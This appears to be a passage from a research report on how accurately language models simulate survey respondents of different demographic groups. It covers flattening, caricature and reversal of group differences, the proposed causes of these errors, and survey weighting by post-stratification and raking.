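All of these results come from older models and from short prompts that name one group or country. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* tested how closely a model can imitate a person when it has far more information about them. Its 1,784 American participants had each answered more than 500 questions about their demographics, personality, abilities and preferences. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 all of a person's answers and had this "digital twin" respond as that person in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes in total. To calculate accuracy, they divided the average gap between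 the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from 1. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 0.83.

To find out who had accurate twins, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict each person's accuracy from 14 demographic facts, and varied one fact at a time while holding the others constant. Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate political views, and for people who attend religious services moderately often.

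The results for education and income fit the idea that models work better for advantaged people. The results for politics and religion fit it less neatly because moderates are not an especially privileged group. A simpler explanation is that the twins' answers bunch near the middle, which would make them closest to the answers of people with moderate views, however much information the model has about those people. The twins' answers varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they were closer to GPT-4.1's answers with no personal information than to the real people's answers.

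The range of accuracy was narrow. Random answers scored 0.629, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.734 with an empty persona, 0.746 with demographics only and 0.748 with all 500 answers. Everything the researchers told the model about a person raised accuracy by only 0.014. A persona that improves average accuracy so little can't do much to remove differences between groups.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison of default skew and persona fidelity for the same groups. The researchers tested two small models that anyone can download, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, on 31 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey. They used about 2,300 respondents per model and personas with up to eight demographic facts. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the real person's.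 Random guessing would get 27 percent.

| Group (approximate number of people) | Llama, default | Llama, persona | Qwen, default | Qwen, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower education (45) | 32.9 | 36.2 | 33.7 | 36.1 |
| Higher education (1,150) | 38.4 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 41.3 |
| Black (206) | 33.7 | 33.9 | 35.2 | 36.8 |
| White (1,500) | 38.0 | 37.3 | 40.3 | 40.7 |
| Low income (510) | 34.7 | 36.6 | 36.9 | 38.5 |
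| High income (199) | 37.1 | 37.3 | 40.0 | 40.5 |
| Aged 20–29 (510) | 36.5 | 37.0 | 38.6 | 39.8 |
| Aged 60 and over (470) | 37.4 | 36.7 | 39.6 | 40.5 |

Taday Morocho and colleagues stress that personas brought no consistent improvement overall and can shift errors from some groups to others. They are right, but the shift in these rows was mostly for the better. In both models, the persona narrowed the gaps by education, race and income, although in Llama it did so partly by making the simulated answers of better-represented groups less accurate. The gap between white and Black respondents was still 3.4 points in Llama and 3.9 in Qwen, too large to be sampling noise with this many people. Older people, whom OpenAI's and AI21's early models simulated so badly, were simulated about as accurately as people in their twenties.

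The largest changes came in the smallest groups. Taday Morocho and colleagues warn that personas can distort these groups disproportionately, though they acknowledge that some of the change is noise. For example, the survey included four farm owners. Adding a persona raised Qwen's matches with them from 33.6 to 39.5 percent and lowered Llama's from 41.1 to 38.7 percent. Four people answering 31 questions give only 124 answers, so each percentage has a standard error of more than 4 points. Rennard and Xypolopoulos likewise found that rare groups' apparent disadvantage in Pew data disappeared once they allowed for sampling noise.

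Pew's digital twins had high error for Black adults, which agrees with the table above. They also had high error for Republicans, but this is harder to explain because it could come from the same tendency toward moderate answers that affected the GPT-4.1 twins or from a lean toward liberals.

### Groups that agree among themselves get better scores

Some of these differences might have little to do with how accurately a model estimates a group's opinions. A model that gets a group's percentages right but assigns the answers to members at random will match fewer individuals when the group's members disagree more. It would match 82 percent of individuals in a group where 90 percent approve of a policy, but only 52 percent in a group where 60 percent approve. A researcher who scores matches with individuals would conclude that the model simulates the second group much worse.

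This affects both the digital twins and the World Values Survey comparison, because both score simulated answers against those of individuals. If Black Americans' answers to the 31 questions were more varied than white Americans', some of the gap would remain even with a perfect simulation. One check is to pair each real person with another random member of the same group and count how often the two agree. That rate is the score a perfect simulation of the group's distribution would get, and a model's shortfall from it is a fairer measure of fidelity than its raw score.

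Scores that compare whole distributions have the opposite problem when a model's answers are close to random. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) put questions from the American Community Survey to 43 models. The answers depended heavily on the order and labelling of the options. For example, models preferred whichever option was labelled A. When they randomized the order, the answers of models of all sizes moved toward an even split across the options.

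A model that splits its answers evenly looks most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Suppose it gives 50 percent to each of two options, while one group splits 55 to 45 and another 80 to 20. The model is 5 points from the first group and 30 from the second, although it has no information about either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, however a model was trained, how evenly a group's own answers were spread predicted how well the model appeared to represent that group.

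This is a serious objection to rankings of default skew, particularly for base models. It's less convincing for text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on one option, far from an even split. Santurkar and colleagues also repeated their analysis with the options in different orders and got the same results. The national comparisons are fairly safe too, since it would be a strange coincidence if people's answers became steadily less evenly spread as their country's cultural distance from the United States increased. But this effect could produce a difference as small as 0.02 between two income groups.

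### Do the errors follow social dominance?

Many researchers explain the results above by saying that models represent wealthy, educated and Western people better because these people write more of the text that models learn from, and because developers recruit raters who resemble them. If this is the main cause of unequal fidelity, the same groups should be simulated worst on most topics and in most models. A researcher could then rank the groups once and use that ranking across topics and models.

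*Machine Bias* (2025), by Boelaert and colleagues, rejects this explanation but agrees that models can't stand in for survey respondents. It says the critics are right to be wary, but probably for the wrong reasons. On each topic, the models' answers were strongly biased and varied little. The bias changed at random from one topic to the next, and no social group was consistently favored. Qi and colleagues summarize the position as the view that models have their own response patterns, which don't match those of any group.

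The argument also explains why other researchers keep finding favoured groups, which strengthens it. If a model gives nearly the same answer to a question whoever it is imitating, the real group whose answers happen to be closest will look well represented. That group will differ from question to question. A study of a few questions will therefore always find a favoured group, but a group that is simulated well in one survey may be simulated badly in another.

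Other evidence supports this. Using the same groups and questions, da Silva and colleagues found almost no relationship between which groups were far apart in the simulations and which were far apart in reality. Santurkar and colleagues divided the OpinionQA questions into 23 topics and counted how often the group that a model matched best overall was also the one it matched best on a single topic. This happened 39 to 62 percent of the time, depending on the model. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which leaned liberal overall, were closest to conservatives on religion.

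Those percentages are also evidence against a purely random bias, though. The data has five income groups, so chance alone would give about 20 percent agreement for income. The models did favour some groups over others, but which groups they favoured changed often.

The other opposing study, *Tastes without distinction*, comes from the sociology of culture. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated the 9,249 people who took a 2012 American survey of arts participation. They described each person to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 by age, sex, race, ethnicity, education, income and whether the person lived in a city, and asked which of 17 kinds of music the person liked. They collected 554,940 simulated responses.

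The simulated respondents liked far too many genres. Real respondents liked 24 percent of the genres on average, while simulated ones liked between 40 and 46 percent. In GPT-4.1's simulation of the United States, 82 percent of people enjoyed folk music, compared with 19 percent in the survey.

Ma and colleagues compared the list of genres each person liked with the simulated list. They used Jaccard distance, which is the share of all the genres on the two lists that appear on only one of them. The distances were greater for white people, people with more education and people with higher incomes, the reverse of what we would expect if the dominance explanation were right. Only the gender difference fitted that explanation, with greater distances for women than for men. All the demographic characteristics together explained 6 percent of the variation in distance from person to person.

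Ma and colleagues conclude that a bias toward WEIRD populations explains little of the error. Their separate results for popular genres (those that appeared in the American singles charts) and other genres complicate this conclusion. Each figure in the table is the change in distance associated with a characteristic when the others are held constant. A positive number means that the models simulated those people worse.

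| Characteristic | 8 popular genres | 9 other genres | All 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −0.06 | +0.09 | +0.02 |
| Lives in a city | +0.07 | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Woman | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Each extra year of education | +0.003 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Variation explained by all characteristics | 21% | 20% | 6% |

The models simulated white people better than others on pop, country and hip-hop, and worse on classical music, folk and opera. City dwellers showed the opposite pattern. These effects largely cancelled when the two sets of genres were combined, so demographics seemed to explain very little of the variation in accuracy. Within each set, they explained about a fifth of it, which is quite a lot for musical taste.

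This study scores matches with individuals, as the digital twin research does, so its group comparisons have the same weakness. The models exaggerated how much rich people like classical music and jazz. This would add wrong genres to rich people's lists and may explain part of the result for income.

### A small standing difference and a large changing one

The two sides disagree less than they seem to if fidelity has one part that stays the same across questions and another part that changes. Take two groups, A and B. On question *q*, let *D*_q be the size of the simulation's error for group A minus the size of its error for group B. Then

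*D*_q = *d* + *v*_q,

where *d* is the average difference over all the questions of some kind, and *v*_q is what is peculiar to the question. The dominance explanation is a claim about *d*. *Machine Bias* is a claim that *v*_q is large and that *d* is close to zero.

Suppose that the model's error is on average 2 points larger for group A, and that *v*_q is independent between questions and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a single question, the model will do worse for group A only 58 percent of the time. If a researcher averages over four questions, this rises to 66 percent, which is still hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 questions, it rises to 98 percent.

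A study with hundreds of questions can therefore find a reliable disadvantage for a group, while a study of a few topics finds errors that seem to fall at random, and both can be correct about the same model. The published studies fit this pattern, with the clearest rankings coming from Santurkar, Durmus and Atari, which used between 262 and 2,556 questions each. But errors on real questions about the same topic tend to be correlated, so a researcher would learn much less about other topics from 100 questions about immigration than this calculation suggests.

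The size of *d* also depends on which groups a study compares. People in Ethiopia and the United States give very different answers to the World Values Survey, so a model whose default answers are close to the American ones will be far from the Ethiopian ones on many questions, and *d* will be large. Rich and poor Americans differ much less, so the same lean toward one group produces a small *d*, which the peculiarities of each question can easily hide. This is probably why the evidence for dominance is strong between countries and mixed within them.

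This can't fully reconcile the findings, because in the data on musical tastes the difference between white and other respondents changed sign between two sets of genres, each large enough to give a clear result. Here *d* depends on the subject, so more data would not reveal a single value. Its average over all 17 genres depends on how many of each kind the survey happened to include.

Models simulate some groups less accurately than others, with or without a persona, and this is true of both old and newer models. Which groups are simulated worst varies between studies. More educated people were simulated more accurately in the digital-twin study and the World Values Survey results, but less accurately in the study of music. Black Americans were simulated less accurately than white Americans in the World Values Survey comparison, and the order was reversed overall in the study of music. Old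 age was among the characteristics linked to the lowest accuracy in 2023, but it made little difference in 2026.

A narrower ranking may hold for questions about politics and values, the subject of most opinion surveys. The evidence on race, education and poorer countries tends to support this, though the evidence on countries comes mainly from default answers and older models. Researchers could test it directly by randomly dividing a large survey's topics into two halves, ranking the groups in each half by how badly a model simulates them, and correlating the two rankings. A high correlation in several current models would show that a ranking exists for that kind of question, while a correlation near zero would support the argument in *Machine Bias* against a stable ranking.

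Until someone runs that test, researchers can use a published ranking to decide which groups to check first, but not as a substitute for checking. For example, to find out whether a model simulates older Catholics' views on pensions badly, a researcher needs some real answers from older Catholics, preferably about pensions.

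## How simulated group answers go wrong: flattening, exaggeration and reversal

Two simulations can be equally far from a group's real answers and still be wrong in different ways. One might raise everyone's rating by a point, while the other gives every member of the group the same rating. A researcher can fix the first error by subtracting a point from each rating, but this wouldn't fix the second.

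### Four errors in one small country

Suppose a country is split equally between people on the coast and people in the hills. A survey asks them to rate a planned national park from 0 to 10. Five people represent each group, to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Simulation | Coast | Hills | National average | Coast minus hills | Variance within a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
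| Shift | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Flattening | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Caricature | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Muted difference | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Reversed difference | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5 | −2 | 2 |
| Flattening and caricature | 7, 8, 8, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 |

A shift moves everyone's answers by the same amount. Flattening makes simulated members of a group agree with each other more than real members do. Caricature exaggerates what people think sets a group apart, as when hill people who are slightly cool toward the park are simulated as hostile to it. A simulation can also shrink the difference between groups, or reverse it, so that the hill people appear to be the park's supporters.

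A simulation can flatten the differences among a group's members and caricature the differences between groups at the same time. In the last row, for example, everyone on the coast loves the park and everyone in the hills dislikes it. Researchers don't always distinguish the two errors. Wang and colleagues use "flattening" for differences between groups that shrink toward zero, which is called muting in this report.

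One equation covers all the rows. If *m* is the real national average and *m*₉ the real average of group *g*, then

simulated answer = *m* + *d* + *r*(*m*₉ − *m*) + *e*,

where *d* is the shift, *r* is the size of the simulated group difference relative to the real one, and *e* is what is peculiar to the individual. In the table, *r* is 3 for caricature, 0 for the muted difference and −1 for the reversed one. Flattening means that *e* varies too little. Only the shift changes the national average, as long as each group's weight equals its population share, because the differences *m*₉ − *m* then cancel out.

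The total variance of the population's answers is the variance within the groups plus the variance between them. For the real answers this is 2 + 1 = 3, so group membership accounts for a third of the variance. Flattening reduces the total to 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, so group membership accounts for 71 percent, even though the groups are no further apart. Dividing the variance between the simulated groups by the *real* total shows whether the groups have moved apart. The result is 1/3 for the flattened simulation, the same as for the real answers, and 9/3 = 3 for the caricature.

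### Caricature in written answers

*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) was the first systematic attempt to measure caricature. Its definition comes from writing about art, where a caricature exaggerates the features that make its subject recognisable, so a complete distortion does not count as one.

In this study, GPT-4 wrote short texts instead of choosing answer options. In one setting, it wrote a comment about a topic as a described person posting to an online forum. In the other, it wrote that person's answer to one of 30 contentious Pew questions, with the answer options removed. There were 15 descriptions, covering race, gender, age and political ideology, plus a plain "person". GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for each combination of description and topic.

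Cheng and colleagues measured caricature in two steps. First, they trained a classifier to distinguish a persona's texts from those of a plain "person". If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no caricature. Second, they had GPT-4 write as each persona with no topic, and about each topic with no persona. The exaggeration score measures which of these a persona's text on a topic more closely resembles, with scores near 0 indicating the topic-only text and scores near 1 the persona-only text. For example, when the topic was computers and electronics, the simulated nonbinary person wrote mainly about identity, while the plain "person" wrote about electronics.

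The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default, with more than 95 percent accuracy in the interviews. On the forum, exaggeration was highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. The highest five were the same in the interviews, except that an 80-year-old persona replaced the Black one. Scores were lowest for men and women. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones, and scores fell as the health topic became more specific. This is mildly encouraging for surveys, whose questions are usually quite specific.

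However, the caricature score compares GPT-4's simulated answers with its own default texts, not with anything people wrote. If real nonbinary people mention identity more often than others, part of a high score reflects a real difference. The score can also miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women wrote happily about new vacuum cleaners and still had low caricature scores.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities, as Qin, Li and Cheng (2026) describe in *Restoring Heterogeneity in LLM-based Social Simulation*. The models flattened nearly every group, giving answers that covered a much narrower range of meanings than people's did on several measures of diversity. Wang and colleagues also found what they called misportrayal, in which a model answering as a member of a group often resembled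 an outsider imitating the group more than an actual member. This was most noticeable for marginalised groups such as nonbinary people and people with disabilities.

### Answers that follow the profile too closely

Written answers are hard to translate into survey percentages, but Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured both kinds of error in ordinary survey answers. They built a persona for each of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 in each of 28 countries. Each persona contained the respondent's country, nine facts about their life, and their answers about 21 personal values, such as following rules or caring for nature. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each person.

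Suchecki and Florès used the 31 attributes to predict people's real answers and, separately, each model's answers. They tested the predictions only on respondents whose answers they had not used for fitting. The table gives the variance divided by the total variance of people's answers to a question.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance the persona accounts for | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
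| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

The first row uses the same calculation as the national park example. The personas account for about three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, so its answers for different profiles are too far apart. The second row shows flattening, since real people with similar profiles disagree far more than simulated people do. Both errors occur in the same data, as in the last row of the park table.

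Asking a model the same question repeatedly doesn't restore the disagreement missing from its answers. When GPT-5-mini answered three times for each of 1,000 personas, the variance between repeats was 0.098. That is 12 percent of 0.808, the variance in real people's answers that the persona doesn't explain.

The models' mean answers were also off, by an average of 0.44 human standard deviations for Gemini and 0.50 for GPT-5-mini across the 15 questions. Both models overstated Europeans' interest in politics and their sense of responsibility for climate change. In the survey, 55 percent of people said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5 percent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 8 percent of GPT-5-mini's.

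Suchecki and Florès subtracted the shift on each question, then compared the model's answer and the real person's answer with the one expected from someone with that profile. Gemini's answer was closer to the expected one than the real person's was 57 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini's was closer 62 percent of the time. So a simulated respondent is more like an estimate of a group's typical member than a person drawn from the group. Florès founded a company that sells synthetic samples, but these results count against selling them as copies of individuals.

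Pew's digital twins had similar problems on Pew's own panel. According to Wang and colleagues, Pew gave a model each panel member's demographic profile and earlier answers and had it complete new questionnaires as that person. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to give some answers almost unanimously. These two errors must mostly affect different questions, because groups can hardly differ on a question that nearly everyone answers the same way. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, since Suchecki and Florès note that Pew's twins matched people about equally well at low, medium and high reasoning settings.

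### Following the label

A simulated survey may show rich people owning more shares than poor people, as real surveys do, only because the model is responding to the word "income" in the prompt. The match with real surveys therefore doesn't prove that the simulation works. Wang and colleagues devised a test for this problem, using 1,000 members of the Pew panel and 1,513 Americans in the International Social Survey Programme.

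Wang and colleagues gave a model eight of a person's real answers to other questions, together with the demographic profile of someone else chosen at random. The model predicted the person's answer to a new question. They then grouped the same predictions in two ways, by the profile in the prompt and by the real person's characteristics. If the predictions differ more by the profile than by the person's real characteristics, the model is following the profile.

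The models did respond to the profile in the prompt. In the Pew data, the median model's predictions reproduced 36 percent of the real group differences when grouped by that profile, but only 12 percent when grouped by people's actual characteristics. A difference counted as real if it was at least 5 percentage points and clearly distinguishable from zero. The figures for the other survey were 25 and 12 percent. In the Pew survey, people with incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 points more likely than those earning $30,000 to $50,000 to own stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account. The simulated gap was 51 points by the income in the prompt and 2 points by the person's real income.

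Using a label isn't necessarily a mistake. Wang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the real answers, and it followed the shuffled labels too. But it made more use of the eight earlier answers, and its predictions reproduced 27 percent of the Pew differences when grouped by people's real characteristics. A simulation can reproduce well-known group differences from labels alone, so reproducing them is weak evidence that it represents the people in the groups.

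### Differences that shrink or change direction

Following the label works fairly well for income and share ownership but much less well for opinions, even when the prompt contains the right person's profile. Wang and colleagues divided the Pew questions into questions about circumstances, such as savings and debts, and questions about attitudes, such as what the government should do about inequality. The table shows what share of the real group differences each method reproduced.

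| Type of question | Number of real differences | Median language model | Statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | 474 | 76% | 92% |
| Attitudes | 807 | 22% | 77% |

The statistical model has an advantage because it learns from other people's answers to the same question, so it can't be used for a question that no survey has asked. But its results show that the profiles and earlier answers contained enough information to recover most of the differences in attitudes.

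Most of the other differences shrank. The median simulated difference was about a fifth of its real size in both surveys. For example, Black respondents were 20 points less likely than white respondents to say that reducing inequality should not be a federal priority, but seven of the eleven main models put the two groups within 5 points of each other.

Other differences were reversed. Among real respondents, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but in seven models atheists were more likely to say so. Overall, when two groups really differed and a model produced a clear difference between them, the model's difference was in the wrong direction about one time in nine. The rate was about a quarter for religious groups in the Pew data and almost half for groups by ethnic origin in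 the other survey.

Simulated differences by religion and ethnic origin also shrank the most. The median simulated difference in attitudes between religious groups was zero, while differences in their circumstances kept 63 percent of their real size. Differences by ethnic origin kept 1 percent of their real size, compared with 71 percent for household income.

Wang and colleagues point out that researchers who put respondents' religion or ethnic origin in a prompt expose data that European law protects as especially sensitive, yet get some of the least accurate results.

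Average accuracy doesn't show these reversals. Adding the correct profile brought Llama 3.1 8B's group differences 1.9 points closer to the real ones on average, but it also increased the number of reversed differences by 104. Larger models reproduced a higher share of the Pew differences than smaller ones from the same family, by 6 to 18 points. The best models tested, including three commercial ones, reproduced about 60 percent of the differences, while the statistical model reproduced 82 percent.

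### Why it happens

Researchers have proposed several causes, which explain different errors.

One possible explanation is that models learn about some groups from text that outsiders wrote. The best evidence is that Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found that simulated group members resembled outsiders' imitations of them. This would also explain reversals, since outsiders can be wrong about which way a group leans. In Wang, Shan and Ku's data, six of the eleven models made Americans of Mexican origin less likely than those of English origin to think that American ancestry matters for being truly American, while the survey found the opposite. The statistical model reversed none of the differences by ethnic origin, so the wrong association probably doesn't come from the respondents' answers.

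This evidence is indirect because none of these researchers changed a model's training text to see the effect. Also, not every reversal fits a familiar stereotype. Outsiders often imagine atheists as further to the left than Catholics, so a model that reproduced this stereotype would have gotten the direction of their difference on retirement income right.

A second proposed cause is training that rewards the most common answer. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, found that GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 badly underrepresented minority opinions within groups on abortion and immigration, and offered a short proof of why this might happen. Suppose that a fraction *p* of people hold a view, and that a model expresses it with probability *q*. If training rewards the model whenever its answer matches the view of a random person, the chance of a reward is

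*qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*).

This rises with *q* whenever *p* is above one half, so the best strategy is to express the majority view every time.

The proof depends on that kind of reward. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text and is scored on the probabilities it assigns. The expected score is *p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*), which is highest when the model's probability *q* equals the real proportion *p*, so this stage rewards matching the real proportions. Qin and colleagues also blame this stage for suppressing minority opinions, but the mathematics doesn't support that unless the researcher then takes only the most likely answer. The later stage, training on human feedback, is a more likely cause.

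The experimental case for this cause of flattening is fairly strong, although Suchecki and Florès don't claim to have shown it for the two models they tested. They cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that further training makes a model's outputs much less diverse. They also cite Grief-Albert and colleagues (2026), who found that base models matched the distribution of answers in Pew's panel better than their further-trained versions did, and preserved more of the demographic structure. Jang, Lee and Kim (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions, when answering repeatedly as the same persona, gave the same answer every time on more than half of the questions.

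Always choosing a group's most common answer can also exaggerate or shrink differences between groups. Suppose that 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another support a policy. If a model gives each group's majority answer, simulated support is 100 and 0 percent, and a 10-point gap becomes 100 points. If actual support is 90 and 60 percent, simulated support is 100 percent in both groups, and a 30-point gap disappears. With two answer options, this method can't reverse which group is more supportive as long as the model has the right majority for each group, so reversals must have another cause, such as wrong information about the groups.

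### Cues close to the question

A third explanation is that models give too much weight to whichever part of a persona sounds most like the question. When Suchecki and Florès asked how responsible people feel for reducing climate change, the persona's answer about caring for nature accounted for 62 percent of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers that the persona could predict. For real people it accounted for 25 percent, and their country mattered more. Across all 15 questions, country accounted for 32 percent of the predictable variance in people's answers but only 9 percent in GPT-5-mini's.

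The researchers then removed the three most influential attributes for each question from 1,000 personas. The variance that the persona accounted for fell by about half, from 0.427 to 0.230, which shows that GPT-5-mini's answers depended on those attributes. Its answers also became less varied with less information, as the most common option's share rose from 45 to 55 percent. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing only the strongest attribute made the second strongest the best predictor on 13 of the 15 questions.

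The models' answers depended on about as many attributes as people's did, or slightly more, but the models gave too much weight to attributes close in meaning to the question. The common summary of this kind of result, that models rely on a few cues, therefore isn't quite right. The prompt may have contributed to the excess weight, because the personal values always came last, just before the question, and the researchers didn't try other orders.

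Adding more detail to the profiles doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Qin and colleagues tried six sets of attributes with two models on an American climate survey. Moderately richer profiles sometimes helped, but longer ones didn't reliably help and could make the differences between groups less accurate. For *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built GPT-4.1 twins using more than 500 answers per person, yet the twins' answers correlated only about 0.2 with the real people's answers.

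### Information that doesn't reach the answers

A model may also contain better information about groups than its answers show. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) looked for such information inside Mistral-7B, a small base model, using 169 groups defined by two attributes, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29.

For each pair of groups, Robbani measured how much their real answers to Pew surveys differed and how much the model's internal activity differed when the prompt named one group or the other. If groups that disagree more in reality also differ more inside the model, the two measures will correlate. At the best locations in the model, the correlation was as high as 0.63, after a correction for having searched more than a thousand locations. It was highest for groups defined by age and party or by education and income, and weak for those defined by race and religion.

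Little of this information reached the answers. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt, Robbani found, moved the predicted answers only about 0.004 closer to the new group's real ones, compared with a total error of about 0.37. This is a net figure, so the answers may have moved more, but partly in the wrong direction. In one example, two age groups' real answers differed by 11 points, but changing the persona moved the prediction by only 1.7 points.

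Robbani also trained a simple formula to predict a group's answers from the activity of a single component of the model. These predictions were 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey than the model's own answers. Most of the improvement came from better predicting how people in general answered each question, rather than how groups differed. For groups defined by age and party, the formula's best predictions had an error of 0.211, while repeating the average of other groups' real answers had an error of 0.133. On individual questions, the formula ranked the groups barely better than chance. The model seems to represent roughly which groups tend to disagree, but not in enough detail to predict what they disagree about.

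This could explain some muting, but it's the least established of the causes. The experiments that changed the model's internal activity covered only Mistral-7B, and they affected its answers most for race and ideology, where its internal map was among the weakest. But Mistral-7B is a base model, so the results suggest that training on human feedback isn't the only reason simulated groups look alike.

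### Exaggerated or muted?

Pew's twins exaggerated differences between groups, while Wang and colleagues, using answers from Pew's panel, found that most simulated differences were much too small. A single model can exaggerate some differences and understate others, so these results don't contradict each other.

Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical real answer for each profile, then calculated how much the simulated answer changed when the real one changed by one point. If this slope is above 1, the model exaggerates the real differences between profiles, and if it is between 0 and 1, the model understates them.

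| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Can most people be trusted? | 2.01 | 1.09 |
| How satisfied are you with life? | 1.55 | 1.14 |
| Should children learn obedience? | 1.44 | 1.28 |
| Should the country admit immigrants of other ethnic groups? | 1.03 | 0.66 |
| Are people mostly helpful? | 0.99 | 0.56 |
| How interested are you in politics? | 0.28 | 0.21 |

The average slopes were 1.15 and 0.91, close enough to 1 that someone who looked only at the averages might think the differences were about right. But Gemini would exaggerate group differences in a survey about trust and obedience and understate them in one about political interest. The error also depends on which attribute is compared. GPT-5-mini gave personal values far too much influence and country too little, so its answers will exaggerate differences between people with different values and may understate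 differences between countries.

Personas account for two to three times as much variance in the models' answers as in people's, but much of the extra variance doesn't follow real differences. These slopes imply that the part that does follow them averages about 0.32 of Gemini's 0.617 and 0.20 of GPT-5-mini's 0.468. The rest consists of differences between profiles that real people mostly don't show, so it is more accurate to call them invented than exaggerated.

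Differences that a simulation invents are easy to miss. Wang and colleagues examined only pairs of groups that really differed by at least 5 points. That is a sensible way to test whether a simulation preserves known differences, but it excludes pairs that agree in reality and disagree in the simulation. It also makes muting more likely to appear, because some of the largest differences in any sample are partly due to chance. This selection can't explain most of the muting they found, since it also applied to the statistical model, which kept 74 percent of the typical difference in the Pew data and 55 percent in the other survey. Their eleven main models were fairly small ones that anyone can download, and the larger ones did better.

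To learn which error a simulation makes, a researcher therefore needs to test it on the particular attribute and kind of question. The test should include some pairs of groups whose real answers are nearly the same, such as people on the coast and in the hills on questions unrelated to the park.

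## What survey weights correct and what they assume

Shifted, caricatured and reversed answers are all errors in what simulated people say. Statisticians developed survey weights to correct a different problem, a sample with the wrong mix of people. Researchers who simulate surveys also use these weights, which depend on an assumption that human polls don't always meet.

### Post-stratification and raking

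Some people are much harder to survey than others. If their opinions differ from other people's, the raw result will be wrong. Pollsters therefore compare their sample with official statistics and give more weight to the answers of underrepresented people.

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people whether they support a new railway. The table divides them into four cells by age and education.

| Cell | People in the sample | Population, per 1,000 | Support in the sample | Weight from post-stratification | Weight from raking |
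|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 300 | 200 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Under 50, no degree | 100 | 300 | 80% | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 50 or over, degree | 150 | 100 | 40% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 450 | 400 | 20% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Without weights, support is 41 percent. Post-stratification gives each respondent a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. People under 50 without a degree make up 30 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the sample, so each of their answers counts three times, and the group's share of the total weight rises from 10 to 30 percent. Weighted support is 0.2 × 60 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.4 × 20 = 48 percent.

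Raking is for a pollster who knows only the separate totals, here that half of the population is under 50 and 30 percent have a degree. It adjusts for one characteristic at a time:

1. The sample has 400 people under 50 and should have 500, so the pollster multiplies their answers by 1.25 and those of the 600 older people by 0.83. The four cells now count as 375, 125, 125 and 375 people.
2. That makes 500 graduates where there should be 300. The pollster multiplies graduates by 0.6 and everyone else by 1.4, which gives 225, 175, 75 and 525.
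3. The second step has upset the ages, as people under 50 are back to 400. The pollster repeats both steps until the counts settle, at 250, 250, 50 and 450.

These counts match both totals and give 46 percent support, 2 points below the correct figure of 48. Raking falls short because it preserves the sample's association between age and education, which is stronger than the population's. It would still have given 48 percent if having a degree made the same difference to support at every age, but here a degree lowers support among younger people and raises it among older ones.

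Pollsters often rake anyway, because they don't have population figures for every combination of characteristics or because some combinations have no respondents to weight. Many polls match some combinations but not all. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer 2026), a Pew study, matched a sample to eight sets of census figures, most of them for pairs of characteristics such as age and gender.

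Both methods assume that, within a cell, the people who answered resemble those who didn't. Suppose only 60 percent of all people under 50 without a degree support the railway, and the 100 who answered were unusually keen. True overall support is then 42 percent. The post-stratified estimate of 48 is 6 points too high, while the raw figure of 41 is only 1 point too low because its two errors happen to nearly cancel.

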